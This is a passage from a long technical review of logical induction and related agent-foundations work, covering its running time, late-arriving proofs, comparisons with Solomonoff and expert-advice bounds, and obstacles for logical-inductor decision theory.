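
The probability of A rises from 50% to 52%, although neither A nor B has become certain. The person did learn the result of the test for certain, as a defender of Bayes could point out, but that result is also a mathematical fact, so a coherent reasoner would have known it from the start.

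Jeffrey's rule keeps the link between the two statements fixed, so A is 60% likely if B is true and 40% likely if B is false, both before and after the test. But more thought might change the link. The person might decide that A has nothing to do with B and give each of the four cases a probability of 25%. Demski calls this a fluid update, and no single fluid update is irrational as long as it doesn't raise a probability from zero.

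If almost any single change in belief is allowed, some other constraint has to distinguish reasoning from random drift. *Radical Probabilism* replaces Bayes' rule with the requirement that nobody can exploit the sequence of beliefs as a whole.

One is that present beliefs must equal the average of expected future beliefs. Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture 50% and expects an afternoon's thought to leave them at either 80% or 30%. They must then give the first outcome a probability of 40%, because

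0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

If they thought the two outcomes equally likely, the average would be 55%, so they should move to 55% before lunch. They can end the day at either figure without new evidence, but they can't predict which way their estimate will move on average. A logical inductor obeys a version of this rule in the long run.

Beliefs must also settle eventually, which Bayes' rule alone does not ensure. Suppose a person is sure that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time and gives each theory 50%, but the coin is fair. Whenever heads and tails are equal in number, the person is back at 50%, and the next toss moves them to 67% for one theory and 33% for the other. With a fair coin, the counts become equal infinitely often, so the person's beliefs never settle. The person follows Bayes' rule, yet a trader could keep buying shares in a theory from them at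 33 cents and selling them back at 67.

Including the theory that the coin is fair would fix this example. But Demski argues, in an invented dialogue between Jeffrey and a dogmatic opponent, that a real reasoner always leaves out the truth, because the world is too big for anyone to model completely. A logical inductor's beliefs converge even though none of its traders has a correct theory of the whole world.

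The third consequence is calibration. If statements that a person rates at 80% turn out true 90% of the time, the person should raise their estimates, even without a theory that explains the error. People who check their own forecasts do this routinely. This kind of correction fits poorly into Bayes' rule, in which beliefs change as evidence shifts the probabilities of a fixed set of theories.

It is less obvious how much of this clarity comes from logical induction. Jeffrey seems to have begun developing his philosophy in the 1950s, with no interest in logical uncertainty, and Demski says that it contains most of the same insights. Logical induction added a reason to care about them, because updates that follow no known rule seem more important once one considers a reasoner that cannot foresee the results of its own calculations. Logical induction also supplied an algorithm that shows in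 full where such updates could come from.

It also contributed two finer points. First, the argument for calibration works only if a risky strategy with unlimited gains counts as exploitation, as it does under the criterion. Demski was unsure whether other versions of Jeffrey's theory imply calibration at all. Second, the philosopher Brian Skyrms had derived a strong form of self-trust, in which anyone who knew their own future probability for a statement would adopt it at once. Garrabrant and colleagues used self-referential statements to show that this requirement is too strong, and they weakened it.

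Logical induction also changes what counts as a good prediction. For example, someone might have to predict a sequence whose nth bit is 1 if a theorem prover proves the nth sentence of arithmetic and 0 if the prover refutes that sentence. If they are graded only when each bit arrives, they can score perfectly by running the same prover slightly faster, even though they have no useful estimate until just before the prover finishes. Logical induction uses betting to test their beliefs at every moment, so they have to make sensible estimates long before the answer arrives.

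### An agent smaller than its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes these ideas part of a broader account of what is wrong with standard theories of rational agents. Those theories describe an agent like Alexei, who plays a video game. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his head and never has to think about himself. A real agent is more like Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. She therefore can't store a complete model of that world, and the true description of it is not among the hypotheses she can consider.

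Logical uncertainty is one of Emmy's problems. She would do badly if she started with probabilities for mathematical statements and applied Bayes' rule whenever she proved something, because no computable set of probabilities is consistent with everything the axioms imply. Every hypothesis she started with would therefore be wrong somewhere, and as she proved more theorems her beliefs would swing wildly without approaching sensible estimates.

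A reasoner cannot avoid every bad bet, so Demski and Garrabrant ask what else could characterise good mathematical reasoning. One answer they give is to limit how much the bookmaker offering the bets may compute, as logical induction does.

Demski and Garrabrant also defend theories that nobody can run. They imagine a programmer who complains that a theorist's model would take far too long on any computer. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that faster programs also do. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but they warn that the feature that makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it unlike the thing it should explain. They had AIXI in mind, which gets its results by being much larger than its environment. Logical induction avoids this fault, since LIA is computable and can reason about itself. But it still succeeds by running through every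 polynomial-time strategy, which a system with a fixed amount of computing power can't do.

They use the result only briefly, and more cautiously than one might expect given that Garrabrant was its lead author. They call it "an early attempt" at a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory for mathematical uncertainty, and still list how to combine logic with probability among the major open problems. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that logical induction solved the problem in 2016, but it fits the view that the result helped people understand the problem properly.

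Demski and Garrabrant worried that developers would build powerful AI systems while using the wrong basic concepts, and they thought the research community was unlikely to correct those concepts merely by trying to make AI more capable. They did not expect to match each puzzle with a fault in some future AI. For example, they were not worried that a system would cause an accident because it was "bad at counterfactuals". They compared their research to science and most other alignment research to engineering.

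### What a mathematician did with it in 2026

In his September 2026 invitation to mathematicians, Levine similarly uses logical induction as a concept that fills a gap in the theory of programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

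Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, though it might seem that they would wait for each other forever. The logician Martin Löb proved that if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", it also proves φ. Let φ be "both copies cooperate". If φ had a proof, each copy would find it and cooperate, which would make φ true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. Both copies find that proof and cooperate.

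FairBot either finds a proof or does not, so it cannot express degrees of confidence. A logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" would provide them, but Levine gives the idea one paragraph and does not design a program that acts on the price.

The open problem at the end of the section concerns a different theorem, by Andrew Critch, another author of *Logical Induction*. Critch studied a FairBot that only looks for proofs up to a certain length, and used a bounded version of Löb's theorem to show that two copies of it cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine asks how high the limit has to be. More exactly, if the premise of Löb's theorem has a proof of k symbols, how long might the shortest proof of the conclusion be?

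This theorem has led to further work by others. One group has written computer-checked proofs of cooperation between such programs. While checking the open problem, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof, and in July 2026 Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

Logical induction plays no further part in the paper. It would have fit naturally in the next section, where Levine says that a serious drawback of the classical picture of an agent is that it assumes unlimited computation. But he turns to a theory from neuroscience, in which an agent picks the best approximation to Bayes' rule from a restricted family of simple beliefs. None of the paper's eight open problems is about logical induction. One mathematician's selection can't settle how useful a concept is, but Levine was looking for mathematics that bears on AI safety, and he knew the result well enough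 to explain it.

### Looking for a difference it made

If logical induction is valuable because it clarifies concepts, understanding it should have led someone to do something differently. The clearest examples are *Embedded Agency* and *Radical Probabilism*. Both would have been different without the result, and they influenced how people in the same community think about rational belief. But both are also works of theory, and Garrabrant and Demski were colleagues at MIRI.

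Without "Logical Induction", Open Philanthropy would probably have made a different decision about its 2017 grant, which owed much to one reviewer's enthusiasm. But that decision was about which researchers to support, and nobody had to use the new concepts to make it.

None of these works identifies an experiment or an AI system that somebody designed differently because of logical induction. Demski wrote in 2020 that he would have expected a fully successful project to produce new practical reasoning tools that openly break Bayes' rule, but he acknowledged that he still had none to offer. His examples included a revised information theory and a counterpart to Bayesian networks, the diagrams that let programs calculate efficiently with many related probabilities. The practical advice in his essay, such as asking experts for ratios showing how strongly their evidence points each way and multiplying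 them, comes from Jeffrey and Pearl.

Soares's analogy with Bayesian justifications in machine learning suggests that clear concepts leave a trace when they spread, since an engineer can point to the penalty in a formula and say what it assumes. This counts against the possible defense that such concepts spread without one. After ten years, logical induction has no comparable example. One may still appear, because ideas can take decades to reach that stage, but for now the claim of practical value rests on expectation.

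The same dispute came up about the whole field in August 2025, after Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, tried to explain what kind of research it is. Mathematicians can study axioms that don't describe anything real, while scientists look for theories that fit observations. Altair placed agent foundations somewhere between the two, as mathematics about a real phenomenon. He found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his own work. A commenter replied at length that experiments are how one finds out whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything real.

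Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, which deals with energies that no experiment can reach. He thought the field was similarly insulated from testing because it studies idealised superintelligent systems and treats humans and existing AI mainly as examples for its models to fit. Altair answered that he wanted a general theory of agency that could make testable predictions about present and near-future systems. Showell said he would like to see such predictions, but that the field's persistent failure to connect its ideal models with real systems made him doubt the models' relevance. Altair replied that most researchers in the field do not work by reasoning about ideal superintelligences, and that Showell did not seem to know the range of their work.

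That reply corrects a generalisation but doesn't supply a prediction. Cole Wyeth, who works on related theory, had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences drawn from Solomonoff's ideal distribution without any special training, and apparently they were. He also cited Peter Bloem's finding that first training a model on similar data improved its later performance on text. Wyeth called the connection very loose, but it is the sort of evidence Showell had asked for, and it shows that an ideal theory of prediction can suggest experiments on real models. However, that theory was Solomonoff's, from the 1960s, and nobody in the exchange offered a similar prediction from logical induction.

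## Whether it says anything about a reasoner with finite time

Almost every theorem in *Logical Induction* concerns how prices behave in the long run. Admirers mostly accept this, because they want an ideal of good reasoning and never planned to run it. Critics such as Dewey ask what the ideal implies for a system that has to act before a deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues conceded part of the criticism when their introduction called LIA's account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is less clear whether the problem is only with LIA, which a better algorithm might replace, or also with the criterion.

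### How long the algorithm takes

LIA's running time depends on the order in which it lists the traders and the candidate prices. Garrabrant and colleagues left both orders open because they cared more about clear definitions than about speed, so LIA has no definite running time. They described the running time as "abysmal".

A rough calculation shows how long LIA's search for prices could take. Suppose that on day 20 the firm trades ten sentences, and LIA tries prices in steps of 1/2²⁰, about a millionth of a dollar, to match that day's limit on the firm's gain. Each sentence then has about 2²⁰ possible prices, so there are about 2²⁰⁰ price lists. For each list LIA checks 2¹⁰ combinations of true and false, which makes about 2²¹⁰ checks, or 10⁶³. A computer that did a billion billion checks a second would need about 10⁴⁵ seconds to do them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds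 old. LIA might find a suitable list early, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

A cleverer search would help only up to a point, because no market with polynomial-time prices can meet the criterion. The proof uses χ, the self-referential sentence from the discussion of continuity, which is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader may not switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price changes, but if the market runs in polynomial time, the trader's program can calculate the price in advance. If that price is below 50 cents, the program places a fixed order to buy one share. Otherwise, it places a fixed order to sell one. Either order is continuous because it doesn't vary with the price, and either gains at least 50 cents. By repeating this with a new sentence each time the last one is settled, the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore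 needs more computing power than the traders it faces. Slides by Garrabrant and colleagues listed polynomial and "preferably quadratic" running time among the things people want from a good reasoner, but the criterion in its standard form rules this out.

### Why there can be no general deadline

The price of every theorem approaches $1, so one would like to know how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can answer this for all theorems. Suppose a program could take any statement φ and any margin, such as 1%, and name a day after which φ's price stays above 99 cents if φ is a theorem. Someone could then find out whether any given φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

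- one looks for a proof of φ;
- the other looks for a margin and a day, later than the deadline for that margin, on which φ's price is still too low.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1. If that limit is 97 cents, for example, the price stays below 99 cents from some day on, so it misses the deadline for a 1% margin and the second search succeeds. One of the searches always ends, so running both would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

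In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had expected something like this. The reviewer imagined someone who must decide after a short time and wants to know how close the current probability is to its final value. They strongly suspected that this question was undecidable, so they didn't think the method was very useful.

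The result is less damaging to logical induction in particular than it looks. The proof uses only the facts that a program can calculate the market's prices and that the market never becomes certain of an unprovable statement, so any other method with both properties has the same defect. The result also concerns only a single rule that sets deadlines for every theorem, so deadlines may still exist for some narrower class of statements. Garrabrant and colleagues did not look for any. They expected that prices that converge faster would take longer to compute each day, and suggested that measuring this trade-off might be a good source of open problems. No published answer seems to have appeared since.

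### What the criterion permits in any fixed period

The earlier example of a logical inductor whose prices all become 0 on day 23 follows from the theorem that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days.

To see why, suppose that a trader exploits a market and somebody then alters the prices of the first 100 days. The trader might now behave differently forever, for example if it buys as many shares each day as φ cost in dollars on day 1. The proof therefore constructs a second trader whose formulas contain the original 100 days of prices as constants. From day 101 on, it places exactly the orders that the first trader placed in the original market. The two traders' net worths can differ only because of the first 100 days, and that difference has a fixed limit. The second trader's gains are therefore still unlimited and its losses still limited, so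 it exploits the altered market. The same argument works in the other direction.

If LIA's prices for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days were replaced with the worst possible ones, $1 for every statement the axioms refute and $0 for every theorem, the result would still meet the criterion. A market that fails the criterion would likewise still fail if it were given excellent prices for the same period. Nobody can therefore tell from a finite record of a system's behaviour, however long, whether the system meets the criterion. This counts against the hope of using the criterion to verify real systems.

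Another of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, also discussing *Inductive Coherence*, argued that a system could meet the standard and still be dangerous, because the standard lets it be certain of something it has not proved as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The reviewer added that a system could be perfectly safe despite missing some class of patterns, if it is suitably unsure about them. The reviewer expected stronger results to come easily from studying a real system such as AlphaGo. If AlphaGo has a winning strategy from one position, it should also recognise that it can win from an earlier position that leads there in one move, and one can study how this kind of coherence improves as the search and the neural network grow. The proposal is reasonable, but the only result the reviewer stated outright is also about the limit, where play becomes perfect with an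 infinitely large search, or with infinite training and a perfectly flexible network.

Computer scientists also accept definitions that ignore any finite number of cases. A program that takes n² steps would still run in polynomial time if it took an extra century on each of its first million inputs. People still find the concept useful because the programs they write rarely behave like that. A defender of logical induction can similarly argue that the markets anyone would build rarely produce nonsense for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days. But this defence depends on how particular algorithms behave, so it needs guarantees about those algorithms in addition to the criterion.

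### Guarantees that hold on every date

Research on prediction from expert advice provides guarantees of this sort. In each round, N experts make forecasts, and a forecaster combines them into its own. The forecaster then learns the answer, and everyone incurs a loss between 0 and 1, such as the squared error. The standard method takes a weighted average of the experts' forecasts. After each round it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number that sets how fast the weights change.

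The proof follows the total weight. It starts at N, with a weight of 1 for each expert, and it can never fall below the weight of the best expert, which after a total loss of L is e^(−ηL). But the total also shrinks whenever the forecaster does badly, by a factor of at most e^(−η × loss + η²/8) per round. Comparing the two after T rounds gives

(forecaster's total loss) − (best expert's total loss) ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

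The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). With 2²⁰ experts, about a million, and a million rounds, this is

√(1,000,000 × 13.86 / 2) ≈ 2,630,

or 0.26% of a point per round. The bound holds for every possible sequence of answers, and a user can calculate it before the first round. It does not ensure good forecasts, since the best expert may be poor, but it limits how much the forecaster loses by not knowing in advance whom to trust.

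Stronger assumptions give stronger bounds. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) considers a Bayesian learner who competes in a market with other learners and has a finite list of hypotheses that includes the correct one. The learner's expected regret, the amount by which it does worse than the best alternative, always stays below a constant. In a simple case, a Bayesian who starts with 2²⁰ equally likely hypotheses gives any sequence of outcomes at least 1/2²⁰ of the probability that the correct hypothesis gives it. On a logarithmic scale, the Bayesian is therefore never more than 20 bits behind, however many rounds have passed.

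### When the answers come late

Both methods learn from answers that arrive promptly, which a reasoner trying to predict statements long before they are proved or refuted does not get. Suppose the reasoner predicts one new statement each day, and the proof or refutation of statement n appears on day 2ⁿ. After a million days, the reasoner has made a million predictions and seen 19 answers. If 2²⁰ experts had all guessed by tossing coins, about two of them would have been right all 19 times.

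A few months before *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied a simplified form of this problem in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, replacing mathematical facts with random outcomes. They wanted to use the results of small computations to predict the results of ones too large to run, such as where a ball ends up in a large simulated environment. In their main example, a forecaster predicts one coin toss once, a second ten times, a third a hundred times and so on, and learns the result of each toss only after predicting it for the last time. This resembles the clusters of statements that made calibration hard to define.

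The best forecast is always 50%, which loses 0.25 per prediction under squared error. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses 0 or 1. Suppose the first three tosses, which account for 111 predictions, are tails, and the fourth, which accounts for another 1,000, is heads. The gambler has then lost 111 points, while a forecaster who said 50% every time has lost about 278. The gambler is well ahead but will fall far behind after the next long run of tails. A second gambler who always predicts tails does well whenever the first does badly. To keep up with both, a forecaster would have to favor the correct outcome on every toss, which nobody can do with a fair coin. The average loss relative to the best expert in hindsight therefore cannot go to zero, even for a forecaster who makes no mistakes.

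One of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers was not convinced that this discredits the usual measure of regret. Averaged over all possible tosses, each gambler loses 0.5 per prediction and the sensible forecaster loses 0.25, so the sensible forecaster has low regret on average. The reviewer was right about the averages, but an algorithm sees only one sequence of tosses, and in that sequence a gambler will repeatedly be ahead.

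In the paper on delays, Garrabrant and colleagues solved the problem with an algorithm they named EvOp. It compares two forecasters only on a chain of predictions where each answer arrives before the next prediction is due, so a gambler gets one chance per toss, however many predictions depend on that toss. If one of the forecasters always gives the best possible predictions, EvOp's predictions converge to the same values. But EvOp discards nearly all the data. In the coin example, it gets only about seven useful comparisons from 1,111,111 predictions.

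Under some extra assumptions, there is a bound on how long EvOp takes to converge. It comes from applying the delay repeatedly. If proofs appear on day 2ⁿ, the sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next term is 2 to the power of 65,536. The number of repetitions depends on how sure one wants to be that EvOp has converged. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that to call such bounds weak "is an understatement". There is no bound for computations that may never finish.

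The reviewers of this paper were harsh. One remarked that "asymptotics is 'easy'" and found it almost self-defeating to use unlimited computing power on a question that arises from a lack of computing power. This reviewer also pointed out that earlier research only needed delays to grow more slowly than time, not to stay below a fixed limit. If the delay in round t is about √t, for example, only about 1,000 answers are missing after a million rounds. Several earlier researchers had also studied learning from whatever answers had arrived so far, and the reviewer thought the paper should have studied the standard weighted average in this way or explained why it would not work. That is a fair criticism, but the reviewer also observed that no algorithm can keep up with the best expert when delays are exponential.

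Later work has not removed this obstacle. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows that a single learner can handle unbounded delays by adjusting its learning rate, because it knows exactly which answers are missing. But one term in the guarantee grows with the number of missing answers. In the example with 19 answers after a million days, 999,981 are missing, and they make up almost the whole term.

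The theorems about logical inductors reflect the same difference between prompt and late answers. One concerns bias, the average gap between prices and truth. If a fast procedure picks out statements so that each answer is available before the next pick, the bias goes to zero. Without this condition, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the bias keeps returning close to zero, and it may move away in between. In the slides, they tentatively concluded that a rational gambler needs to be calibrated only about bets that are settled quickly enough.

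### A bound that LIA does have

Unlike the criterion, LIA itself has a guarantee that holds on every day, because what each trader can win is limited. On any day, the copy of trader k with a loss cap of b dollars is at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars ahead in every plausible world.

Suppose a fast program writes out one theorem a day. The tenth trader on LIA's list puts nearly all its money into each theorem that costs 95 cents or less, waits for the proof, and then does the same again. Its copy with a cap of $1 can win at most 3 × 2¹¹ = $6,144. Each purchase multiplies its money by at least 1/0.95, so it can make only about

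ln 6,145 / ln(1/0.95) ≈ 170

purchases. If every proof arrives by the next day, LIA can therefore price the new theorem at 95 cents or less on only about 170 days after the trader joins. For a trader further down the list, the limit rises by 13 or 14 days per place. This is a finite guarantee much like the ones for expert advice.

With late proofs, the same limit is almost useless. If the proof of theorem n appears on day 2ⁿ and the trader makes its first purchase on day 10, it has to wait until day 1,024 for the second. The third can't come before day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Other traders on the list might correct the prices sooner, but this argument does not show that they will. According to the slides, one lesson of the theory is that learning can outpace deduction "by an uncomputably large margin", but the longer the proofs take, the less we can infer from this calculation about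 when the learning happens.

### Smaller and working versions

The method does not depend on polynomial time, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could admit only traders that run in linear time, or only those whose orders are built from straight-line segments. The market would then face simpler traders, but it would still have to search for prices that suit all of them at once.

A small open-source Python package implements LIA's main steps: the loss caps, the weighted firm and the search for prices. The user has to supply the traders, because running through all possible programs would make even a small test impractical. In one demonstration, a single trader buys "Socrates is a man" whenever it costs less than 80 cents, and the search settles on a price of 80 cents. The package shows that the construction works as described, and it is useful for teaching. But because the user writes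 the traders, it is not evidence that the method can find patterns in mathematics that the user didn't already know about.

LIA needs so much computation partly because a trader's order for one sentence can depend on the prices of all the others. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out in its restatement of logical induction that this is unusual, since in an ordinary market such adjustments emerge from trading. If each order depended only on the price of the sentence it was for, LIA could find each price separately by repeatedly halving an interval, which takes 20 steps for an accuracy of one millionth. Ten sentences would need 200 steps instead of up to 2²⁰⁰ price lists. But the trader that compares φ with ¬¬φ could no longer react to both of today's prices, and the loss caps would also have to change, because they link all the sentences a trader holds.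 The 2024 paper does not try to make LIA faster. It calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, then turns to a different market, for statements that nobody can verify or falsify.

Garrabrant and colleagues also suggested that a program with limited resources might consult a partially trained logical inductor to learn which mathematical facts are probably related to its problem, and occasionally decide to train it further. They called this idea purely speculative. The criterion gives no assurance about a partially trained inductor, because what an inductor does before any given day doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. Such a program would therefore have to rely on bounds for the particular algorithm.

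### The comparison with Solomonoff

The usual reply to these complaints is that Solomonoff's theory of prediction has been influential even though it is in a worse position, since no computer can run it at all. Garrabrant and colleagues made this comparison themselves, and wrote that logical inductors are not meant for practical use and should not be judged against efficient methods of calculating with probabilities. Solomonoff's method combines predictions from many experts, giving more weight to accurate experts and less to complicated ones, and this approach is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would provide a similar approach to logical uncertainty, using traders who each correct one inconsistency instead of experts who predict everything.

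The reply is a good answer to the objection that a theory nobody can run must be useless. It is less convincing about deadlines, because Solomonoff's theory has a finite bound on its errors. If a 1,000-bit program produces a sequence, his method gives that sequence a probability of at least 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. Each time the method gives the next bit a probability of 50% or less and that bit occurs, the probability of the whole sequence falls by at least half. This can therefore happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is.

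The bound also holds when an engineer replaces all possible programs with a list short enough to run. With 2²⁰ equally weighted hypotheses, one of which predicts every bit correctly, there can be at most 20 such failures, by the same proof. Shortening LIA's list of traders also leaves a bound, but it limits the number of settled bets, not the number of days. The two limits are equivalent when answers arrive immediately, as Solomonoff's theory assumes. For statements whose proofs are a long way off, nobody has shown how to turn the ideal into a guarantee that holds by a specific date.

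## Whether a theory of agents could be built on it

Hutter turned Solomonoff's theory of prediction into a theory of agents, AIXI, by adding a rule for choosing actions. A logical inductor likewise only makes predictions, so the obvious plan was to have an agent choose the action with the best expected outcome under the inductor's probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant 2017) explains why this plan fails.

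### A choice between $5 and $10

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. To compare them, it needs to know what it would get from each, including the one it will leave behind. A logical inductor offers a conditional price for this:

P(gets $10, given that it takes the ten) = P(takes the ten and gets $10) / P(takes the ten).

The agent is a program, so the market can learn to predict the statement "the agent takes the ten". If the agent keeps taking the five, the price of this statement falls towards 0 and the ratio becomes unreliable. Suppose both prices on the right should be a tenth of a cent, making the ratio 100%. If the market instead prices the upper one at 0, that price is wrong by only a tenth of a cent, but the ratio is 0%. A logical inductor's errors shrink in the long run, but the lower price shrinks too. Demski and Garrabrant point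 out that an agent that is certain of what it will do has to divide zero by zero.

Garrabrant showed that such an agent can keep making the wrong choice forever. Suppose it faces the same choice every day, and one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the ten is worthless. At a conditional price of 60 cents, for example, the trader sells one share in "takes the ten and gets $10" and buys 0.6 of a share in "takes the ten". The sale pays for the purchase, and both shares are worth nothing if the agent takes the five. Enough of these bets push the conditional price close to 0. The agent then expects $5 from the five and almost nothing from the ten, so it takes the five. The trader loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day. A trader that bet on the ten would be right but would win nothing, because its bets would be void too.

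The agent might learn to take the ten if the money were distributed differently among the traders, but the criterion doesn't require it to. A commenter, William_S, asked whether giving other traders enough money could keep the market open to every action. Sam Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't help if the agent still never took the ten, because the dishonest trader loses money only when the agent takes it.

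Agents that rely on proofs instead of prices have the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that looks for proofs of what each action would bring, and takes the five if it can prove that the five brings more. Let φ be "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". If φ had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. Then φ would be true, because "the agent takes the ten" would be false, and in logic a false condition implies anything. So φ has a proof, by Löb's theorem. Given enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the five.

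### What forced exploration repairs and spoils

The usual remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action whose price is below some small threshold, such as 1%. The price of taking the ten then can't settle below the threshold, because a price that low would make the agent take it. The agent therefore takes the ten on at least about one day in 100, and the market can't predict which days. Each time, the dishonest trader loses its bets. The agent learns what the ten is worth and takes it on about 99% of days.

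This remedy has a price. An agent that makes a million decisions might take the action it considers worse about 10,000 times, and one of those could be a disaster. Garrabrant thought another problem was more serious. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the market's price for "the agent takes the five". It then gets:

| Price of "takes the five" | If it takes the five | If it takes the ten |
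|---|---|---|
| 99% | $5 + $99 = $104 | $10 + $99 = $109 |
| 1% | $5 + $1 = $6 | $10 + $1 = $11 |

An agent that nearly always takes the five gets $104 on most days. When it explores by taking the ten, it gets $109, so it learns to prefer the ten. The market price of "takes the five" then falls to 1%, and the agent ends up with $11. Exploring now gives it only $6, so it never goes back. The experiments mislead the agent because the market can't predict when they will happen. They show what the agent gets from a choice the market didn't expect, but it needs to know what it would get if the market did expect that choice.

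Garrabrant argued that, for the same reason, an exploring agent will learn to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program of similar power that tries to imitate it. This complicates Levine's suggestion of using a logical inductor to estimate the probability that the opponent cooperates, because the agent would also have to know how the opponent's behaviour depends on the agent's.

### Choosing before one knows

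Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee the agent's experiments. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin toss that the predictor hasn't yet learned about. On tails, the agent gets only the bill it takes. On heads, it also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the five on tails.

An agent that always takes the ten gets $10 a day. One that takes the five on tails and the ten on heads averages $57.50, from $5 on tails and $110 on heads. But once the coin has landed tails, the agent can't get the $100, so the ten is worth more than the five. On heads, the $100 depends on what the agent would have done on tails, which it can't affect. It therefore learns to take the ten almost every time, although before the toss it would have wanted to commit to the other policy. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret, which may require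 people to behave the same way whether or not they have one.

A Bayesian agent can solve the problem by going back to its prior, the probabilities it had before it saw the coin, and choosing the policy that looks best under those probabilities. This approach is called updateless decision theory. A logical inductor has no prior of this kind, because it doesn't get its prices by conditioning earlier probabilities on what it has learned. In 2019, *Embedded Agency* still listed combining logical uncertainty with updateless decisions as an open problem.

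### Misleading a mathematician with true theorems

Demski had been trying to construct such a prior for mathematics. The reasoner would start with computable probabilities for mathematical statements and condition on each proof it saw. But in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski showed that someone who chooses which proofs to show it can push its probability for many unsettled statements as high or as low as they like, without telling it anything false.

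The simplest version of the proof is mostly Garrabrant's. Take an unsettled statement A with a probability of 50%. There must be some theorem B whose probability, given A, is at most 50%. Otherwise a program could separate the theorems from the refutable statements by checking which have a probability above 50% given A, and no program can do that. Suppose B's probability given A is 40%. The reasoner's beliefs are then:

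- A and B both true: 20%
- A true and B false: 30%
- A false: 50%

Since B is a theorem, "A implies B" is also a theorem. Its proof rules out the second case, where A is true and B is false, so the probability of A falls to 20/70, or about 29%. The manipulator then looks for another such theorem. Each one at least halves the odds of A, so after ten of them the odds, which started even, are at most 1 to 1,024. Doing the same to "not A" raises the probability of A instead.

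Demski compares this to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. But the reasoner's confidence can rise and fall without limit as it sees more theorems, and an unlucky order of proofs could have the same effect as a manipulator.

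Eisenstat found a prior that resists this, and Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018. The prior adapts Demski's 2012 process of drawing random sentences and keeping the consistent ones, but requires only propositional consistency. Each draw selects a sentence φ with fixed probability μ(φ). Eisenstat interpreted the resulting list as the order in which truths are revealed. When the reasoner sees a proof of φ, it conditions on φ being the next item on the list, not merely on φ being true.

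While a statement A is unsettled, either A or its negation could come next, so the probability of A stays between μ(A) and 1 − μ(not A). The probabilities converge, and their limits depend only on which statements nature eventually reveals, not on the order in which it reveals them.

The protection is weak for most sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a μ above 1%. A commenter on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected that the bounds therefore permit wide swings in the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences. The prior also assumes that nature will keep drawing from the same distribution whatever it has revealed so far, so the reasoner never learns that someone is selecting the proofs. Demski still called logical induction the "gold standard" for logical uncertainty. It can't be manipulated this way either, but it doesn't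 provide the prior that an updateless agent needs.

### Agents that test what hypotheses promise

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) takes a different approach, which doesn't require specifying what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In each round t, an agent faces a finite list of options, chooses one and gets a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It also gives an estimate eₜ of this reward. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward hₜ. The theory can include every hypothesis that runs within some time limit, as logical induction does with traders.

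The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent", or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not too high on average. That is, (1/T) × Σ (eₜ − rₜ), summed over the first T rounds, stays below any positive number from some round on.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It must have followed the hypothesis in a set of test rounds, and the hypothesis's record, Σ (rₜ − hₜ) over those tests, must sink towards minus infinity when one checks it at each rejection.

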